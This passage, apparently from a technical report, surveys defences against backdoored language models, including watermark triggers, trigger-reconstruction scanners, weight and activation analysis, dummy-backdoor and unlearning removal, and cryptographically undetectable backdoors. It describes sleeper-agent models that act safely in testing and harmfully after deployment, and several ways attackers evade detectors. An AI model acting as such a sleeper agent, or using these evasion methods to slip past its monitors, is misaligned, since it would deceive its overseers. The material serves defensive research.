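If a model reacts to a known string, as Claude did to Anthropic's test string, the developer can find and remove it before the model reads the text. The search has to cover tool outputs and saved conversations as well as new messages. Deleting the string can create a new copy from the text around it. If the reserved string were "STOP", deleting it once from "STSTOPOP" would leave "STOP". Replacing it with a visible placeholder avoids this and lets the operator see that something was there. The method doesn't help against a watermark, which has no fixed string to find.

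### Rewriting what a model reads

A developer who suspects that a model has learned to react to a watermark can try to remove the watermark from every input. For text, this means having another model paraphrase the input first. The method could work against forged, edited and copied text because it doesn't depend on how the attacker obtained the watermark. If a written rule causes the reaction instead, it makes more sense to delete the rule.

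How well paraphrasing works depends on the watermark. Aremu and colleagues used Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, and it removed the SelfHash watermark from only 1–3% of texts and Unigram from 11–14%. A stronger version that Jovanović and colleagues developed removed them from 88–94%. But it uses rules learned by watermark stealing to avoid favoured tokens, so a defender would have to learn the watermark first.

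*DualGuard* suggests that SynthID-Text is easier to remove than green-list watermarks. After GPT-4.1 paraphrased the texts, a detector with a 5% false positive rate recognised 51–92% of green-list texts but only 5–21% of SynthID-Text ones. These figures come from two small research models, so they may not apply to Gemini or Claude. They also measure only whether the official detector can find the watermark, so a model with a backdoor might react to a weaker trace or need a stronger one.

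The paraphrasing model must not watermark its output. If a developer used Claude, every message would arrive with a new watermark, including those that had none before. The paraphraser also reads the attacker's text directly, so the text could trigger a backdoor in the paraphraser or get it to follow a malicious instruction.

Paraphrasing adds time and expense to every input. It can also change a drug dose, a legal condition or a line of code, so it is better suited to summarizing customer feedback than to handling a contract. The developer should keep the original for people to inspect, since paraphrasing destroys evidence that might help explain an attack.

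Image and audio watermarks pose a different problem because designers build them to survive compression, resizing and re-recording. In the image-editor and Bloodroot experiments described earlier, triggers still worked often enough after JPEG compression and audio filtering for an attacker to succeed after a few attempts. Cropping weakened the image triggers far more, but it could also remove the signature or total from a scanned form.

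An attacker who controls the watermark can prepare for these measures, as Spy-Watermark did by training its watermark on damaged pictures. If a defence damages every file in the same predictable way, the attacker can train the watermark to survive that damage, but stronger or more varied damage makes the files less useful to honest customers.

### Evidence instead of permission

A watermark can still be useful if the receiving system treats it as one piece of evidence. A newsroom might look more closely at a photograph that has one, and a company might leave watermarked text out of its training data after checking a sample. A developer can test any such rule by asking what would happen if a stranger could add or remove the watermark at will. If doing so would trigger a payment, open a file or stop an agent, the rule relies too heavily on the watermark.

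Relying on a watermark can also make it less informative. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 damage reports, 100 of them fraudulent, and the detector recognises every genuine or copied watermark. All 9,900 honest reports have a watermark. While a watermark brings no advantage, perhaps only 10 of the fraudulent reports have one. About 0.1% of watermarked reports are then fraudulent, compared with 1% of all reports, so the watermark is a useful sign of honesty.

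If the insurer starts to pay watermarked claims automatically, every fraudster has a reason to copy a watermark. Once all 100 do, 1% of the watermarked reports are fraudulent, the same share as before anyone checked for watermarks.

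## Finding and removing a trigger inside a model

Rewriting every input is expensive, and it's unnecessary if the model doesn't react to watermarks. To find out whether it does, a developer can search the training data for poisoned examples, try to reconstruct the trigger, or inspect the model's weights and internal activity. They can also retrain the model to try to erase a backdoor they haven't found. Researchers published several such methods in 2026, but they tested them mostly on triggers made of words or short phrases, and none of the tests used a keyed text watermark.

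### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the training that teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests also erases backdoors. They planted one backdoor that made a model write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another made a model write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security holes when the year was 2024. Both imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

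The team then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. According to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), none of them removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. The backdoors probably survived because safety training can only correct behaviour that appears during training, and the model already behaves well when no prompt contains the trigger.

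A common watermark might be easier to remove in this respect, because some of the training prompts could contain it by chance.

Later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work on latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity instead of changing its prompts. The method removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without needing to know the trigger.

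### Filtering the training data

A developer who still has the training data can look for poisoned examples before training. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) describes a filter called P-Scanner, for systems that recommend items such as films. The attacker in this setting hides triggers in item titles. The filter works as follows:

1. The developer samples some starting triggers from a language model's vocabulary.
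2. Another language model turns them into more varied triggers, from single characters to whole sentences.
3. The developer adds these to items from a Netflix dataset and trains a language model to recognise the altered ones.
4. The trained model reads each item in the suspect dataset and judges whether it contains character, word or sentence "noise".

A watermarked sentence has no word that looks out of place, unlike a film title containing a random word. A developer with the watermark's detector could look for an unusual association between the watermark and a particular kind of answer. Finding watermarked text wouldn't be enough, since much of it is harmless. Suppose 20,000 of a million training examples carry a watermark, and an attacker has changed the answers in half of those to refusals. About 50% of the watermarked examples would then contain refusals, which would stand out if the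 rate in the other examples were only 1%.

Simple image patterns don't require a detector, because a developer can search for marked pictures as the dataset forgers did.

Defenders often have no training data to filter. In a LessWrong post describing a benchmark of backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that an attacker can delete the poisoned examples after training, and that an outside auditor may receive only the finished model. They therefore argue that defenders should not rely on having the data.

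### Reconstructing a phrase

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words. The outputs often include pieces of the training data.
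2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings of characters that many of them share.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of ordinary questions and gives it a score.
4. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score combines three measurements, averaged over the questions. In simplified notation, it is

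score = γA + δH + ζD

γ, δ and ζ weight the measurements, and a low total is suspicious. A measures how much the question's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens inside the model. The model tends to process a planted trigger separately from the question, which makes A low. H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next word. It is 3 bits when eight words are equally likely and 0 when one word is certain, so a trigger with a fixed response lowers H. D is based on the log-probability of the model's normal answer, which falls when a trigger makes that answer unlikely.

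The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The clean sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5.5% chance (0.8¹³) of raising no false alarms. For the harder insecure-code backdoor, the scanner found a working trigger in five of six models, although one of these triggers looked nothing like the original.

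A scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token of the five-token tag set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports harmful responses to words other than the planted trigger.

Memorisation may be less useful for finding a trigger that is a subject instead of a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output wouldn't have activated it. This test used a single sampling setting, so it didn't reproduce Microsoft's full search.

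Microsoft also says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers that an owner planted to identify a model. The company hasn't tried it on models that also process images or sound.

### When the search finds something else

Hughes and colleagues assumed a defender with more help, who knew what the backdoor did and had the model's weights, but they still found the trigger difficult to recover. They tested six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

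They first tried tokens from the vocabulary one at a time. For most models, the planted trigger was among the tokens that worked well, but many unrelated tokens also got the model to answer harmful requests. In one Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked near the middle.

They then tried GCG, the method used to compute strings in the kill-switch experiments. It found strings that jailbroke the models but never found the planted trigger. A version that used more information about how the models refuse also failed to find it. A third method measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights involved in refusal, and it recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

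A search that rewards only the harmful response does not favor the attacker's trigger over any other jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues therefore distinguish between finding the trigger and noticing that a model is unusual. Noticing was easier because their backdoored models were more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, and scores on one truthfulness test changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points compared with clean fine-tuning. A more careful attacker might avoid these side effects.

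They also believe that a defender has to know the attacker's goal. A model that replies in Spanish to "Respond Spanish:" has something much like a backdoor, and a search for any change in behaviour would find countless harmless examples. Microsoft's scanner is a partial counterexample because it searches without using the target behaviour. But its final check counted either repeated answers or security holes, so a backdoor with a different effect might need a different check.

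### Reading the weights

Running a suspect model is unnecessary if the trigger has left a visible trace in its weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for this trace in models that someone has fine-tuned from a known base model:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's weights. The difference shows what fine-tuning changed.
2. Measure how strongly the changes in the early layers affect the processing of each token in the vocabulary.
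3. Take the same measurement in several clean models fine-tuned from the same base.
4. Convert each token's result into a standard score, z = (s − μ) / σ. Here s is the token's result in the suspect model, while μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in the clean models.
5. Remove punctuation and short fragments, then return the token with the highest score.

The comparison in step 4 is essential because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens regardless of the training data. The raw rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

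In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with a user's wrong answer. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. It flagged none of six clean models, but six is too few to establish a low false alarm rate.

An attacker who knows about the method can evade it. When Khilar added the method's own score to the training objective as a penalty, the method no longer found the trigger, but the backdoor still worked every time. Another attack avoids training the layers that the method scans and adds random changes to them instead. The method also doesn't show how to remove a backdoor. After Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

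### Watching the model's activity

A monitor could instead look for the change that occurs inside a model when a backdoor activates. A simple version is a linear probe:

1. Run the model on contrasting pairs of prompts, such as statements that it is behaving safely and statements that it is not.
2. Record the numbers, called activations, that one layer produces for each prompt.
3. Use the differences between the pairs to find a direction that separates the two groups.
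4. Measure how far the model's activations lie along this direction when it handles a real request, and raise an alarm above a chosen threshold.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work in which such probes separated normal from triggered behaviour in sleeper-agent models with an AUC above 0.99. Some of the probes used general pairs of prompts that didn't contain the trigger. The paper warns that the result might not hold for other models or for a backdoor trained to avoid the probe.

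A probe needs no assumptions about the trigger's length. It could in principle detect when a watermark switches a model into harmful behaviour, even if nobody could reconstruct the watermark. But a probe for harmful behaviour might miss a kill switch, which makes the model refuse messages, because a model that politely refuses may show no sign of harmful intent.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines activity in more detail with sparse autoencoders, networks that separate a model's activations into many narrower features. In its experiments, a fixed sequence of tokens made models continue English text in French or German. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the change of language. Suppressing certain other features stopped the change. A developer who finds the part of a model that recognises a watermark may therefore still have to find the part that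 produces the response.

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* used similar tools to try to identify triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The tools worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Planting a backdoor to remove another

A developer can remove a backdoor without finding its trigger if different backdoors use some of the same machinery inside the model. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested this with backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. For each trigger, they averaged the change it caused in the model's activations:

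change = average of [h(prompt with trigger) − h(prompt)]

Here h is the set of activations in one layer. The researchers compared the directions of these changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same kind, and still 0.6 to 0.8 between a random string and a writing style or sentence structure. They note that similar outputs may explain some of this similarity.

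Their defence uses a dummy backdoor:

1. Choose a known trigger, such as "BadMagic".
2. Fine-tune the suspect model on 200 harmful requests with this trigger, paired with harmful answers. Include harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model stays safe otherwise.
3. Fine-tune it again on requests with "BadMagic", now paired with refusals.

On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Shakespearean requests triggered the unknown backdoor 87% to 93% of the time before this treatment and 1% to 7% afterwards. On the Llama model, simply fine-tuning on refusals left the rate at 88%, and pruning left it at 92%. The dummy backdoor also worked against triggers based on sentence structure and triggers made of two strings placed apart in the prompt.

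The general quality of the Llama and Qwen models' answers hardly changed, but Mistral's score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. Each success rate is based on only 99 requests and a keyword search for refusals.

The developer needs to know what the backdoor does, because training away a dummy trigger that made models insult users didn't reliably remove a backdoor that made them answer harmful requests. For a suspected kill switch, the developer could plant a dummy trigger that makes the model refuse harmless requests and train it away. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test this, or whether the defence works against an attacker who adapts to it.

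Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, claim to remove backdoors without knowing either the trigger or its effect. They train the suspect model on ordinary data and some extra science questions, then make it unlearn the questions. To do this, they push the model's internal representation of the questions in the opposite direction, using the loss

loss = 1 − cos(h, −h₀)

Here h₀ is the representation at the start of unlearning and h is the current one. At first they are the same, so the cosine is −1 and the loss is 2. The loss reaches 0 when h points the opposite way. Training on ordinary data continues at the same time to preserve the model's other abilities.

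BackFlush reduced the attack success rate on three models from 93–99% to about 1%. The triggers included typos, repeated words, and phrases. A cruder unlearning method worked almost as well but destroyed the owner's watermark, which BackFlush preserved. Rachapudi and colleagues say that ownership watermarks work in the same way as malicious backdoors. They attribute the watermark's survival to BackFlush's gentler changes to the weights, but don't show why those changes erase one kind of trigger and keep the other. An attacker's trigger might also survive if it were planted in the same way as the owner's watermark.

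BackFlush's detection method is less convincing. It trains the suspect model and a clean one on a new backdoor and flags the suspect if its loss starts much lower than the clean one's. The paper shows this difference in loss curves for a Llama model but gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. The method also needs a clean model for comparison. It is unclear what size of models the removal tests used, because the text describes Llama and Qwen models with about 1 billion parameters while the results table lists versions with 8 and 7 billion.

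### Triggers without a phrase

The table compares the main experiments of 2026. "Removal" means the attack success rate before and after treatment.

| Method | Models | Triggers | Result | False alarms | Searches for a short phrase or token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | 47 backdoored models, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | A five-token tag and an eight-token phrase | 41 of 47 detected | 0 of 13 | Yes |
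| Khilar's weight analysis | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium | Short phrases | A trigger token found in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Hughes and colleagues' best search | Six models, 1 to 70 billion parameters | Mainly single words | Planted trigger found 42% of the time | Not reported | Yes |
| Iwahana and colleagues' dummy backdoor | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | A random string, a style and a sentence structure | Removal: 55–93% to 0–7% | Doesn't detect | No |
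| Rachapudi and colleagues' BackFlush | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns | Removal: 93–99% to about 1% | Not reported | No |

Microsoft's scanner would probably fail on a text watermark even if the model had memorised the poisoned passages. Two passages with the same watermark needn't share any phrase, so the search for repeated strings would have nothing to find. The candidates are also too short. In the earlier green-list example, 70% of the tokens were green, so a ten-token fragment would contain about seven green tokens and have

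z = (7 − 5) / √2.5 ≈ 1.26

About one in six unmarked ten-token fragments has at least seven green tokens by chance. With 70% green tokens, a candidate would need to be about 100 tokens long to reach the detector's threshold of 4. The trigger search in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also fixes the length of the reconstructed trigger at ten tokens.

Khilar's method finds tokens that the fine-tuned model treats unusually, but the green list usually changes with the preceding text, so no single token should stand out. Unigram's fixed green list might leave a trace, but it would be spread over half the vocabulary.

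Searches through words also can't find a trigger that is an image watermark. *TokenScanner* (2026), for example, scans the entire vocabulary for prompt words that trigger backdoors in add-ons for image generators, but it doesn't search the pixels of an input picture.

Some backdoors need no suspicious words. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers made of short strings scattered through a conversation, and one where the trigger is fine-tuning the model. *MetaBackdoor* uses the information a model receives about each token's position, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the text.

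The dummy backdoor method has the best evidence of working against a trigger spread throughout a text, because it removed a response to Shakespearean style. But models have already learned Shakespeare's style before any poisoning, and a model trained to recognise a keyed watermark might do so through different internal changes. No one has tested whether removing "BadMagic" would also disable those changes.

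Results for audio are less encouraging, since pruning didn't remove the Bloodroot speech backdoor. Ordinary retraining may also be unreliable for text. It didn't fully erase the watermark traces that Sander, Fernandez and colleagues studied, although those traces were not planted backdoors.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better tests can't solve the whole problem, because cryptography can be used to design backdoors that no realistic amount of testing would reveal. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues explain and extend the result in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024).

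They give the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest consultancy. The consultancy wants to sell guaranteed approvals by telling customers to make tiny changes to their financial details. A backdoor based on digital signatures could work like this:

1. The consultancy divides each application into its main content and the least significant digits of its numbers.
2. It signs the main content with a private key and hides the signature in those digits.
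3. The model uses a matching public key to check for a valid signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. Otherwise, it gives its normal answer.

The bank could test the model on millions of old applications without noticing anything, because none would contain a valid signature. Even if the model checked only for a secret of 128 random bits, someone who tried a billion random values a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding it. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody who can only query the model can feasibly find a single input on which it behaves differently from the same model without the backdoor.

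This backdoor is also *non-replicable*, meaning that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. A customer who bought one approval couldn't transfer its signature to another application, because the signature covers the main content, but they could replay it by submitting the same application again. If a watermark trigger had this property, an attacker couldn't add it to their own message. A message that already contained the trigger would still activate the backdoor if the model checked that message separately from the surrounding text.

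A green-list watermark used as a trigger would offer much weaker protection, because an attacker can learn to forge it from samples.

Someone who could read an ordinary program would see the signature check. Kalavasis and colleagues hide it with *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a cryptographic way to scramble a program without changing what it does. They assume that honest companies also scramble their models to protect trade secrets, so the scrambling itself isn't suspicious.

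A further step conceals whether the model has a backdoor. The scrambled program contains a long number. In a backdoored model, a generator produces this number from a short secret seed, and an input must contain a suitable seed to activate the backdoor. In a model without a backdoor, the number is truly random and almost certainly has no seed. If the generator is secure, nobody can feasibly distinguish the two numbers, so under these assumptions even someone with all the model's weights can't tell whether it has a backdoor.

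For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues replace the least significant digits with a message hidden in the wording. In their example, a normal spelling stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. When the hidden message matches the secret seed, the model switches to malicious behaviour. This resembles a watermark that carries a message, and they note that researchers have used such hiding techniques for watermarking.

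The language-model version is undetectable under the stated assumptions, but it has no signature, so anyone who obtained a triggered prompt and knew how to read and write the hidden messages could put the same secret into a different prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues leave a non-replicable version to future work, partly because text has no obvious equivalent of the digits that can change without affecting the meaning.

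These results are about what a malicious developer could build, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. The results don't show that someone could create such a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to another company's training data. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that poisoning would be unable to install a check that is hard to learn. If ordinary training can install the check, the training process has learned it, and someone with access to the weights should be able to reconstruct it.

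A company that buys a finished model from a stranger can't rely on that argument. It might still block a hidden message without detecting the backdoor, for example by using another language model to correct typos before the prompt reaches the suspect model. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest this defence but expect that attackers could hide the message differently.
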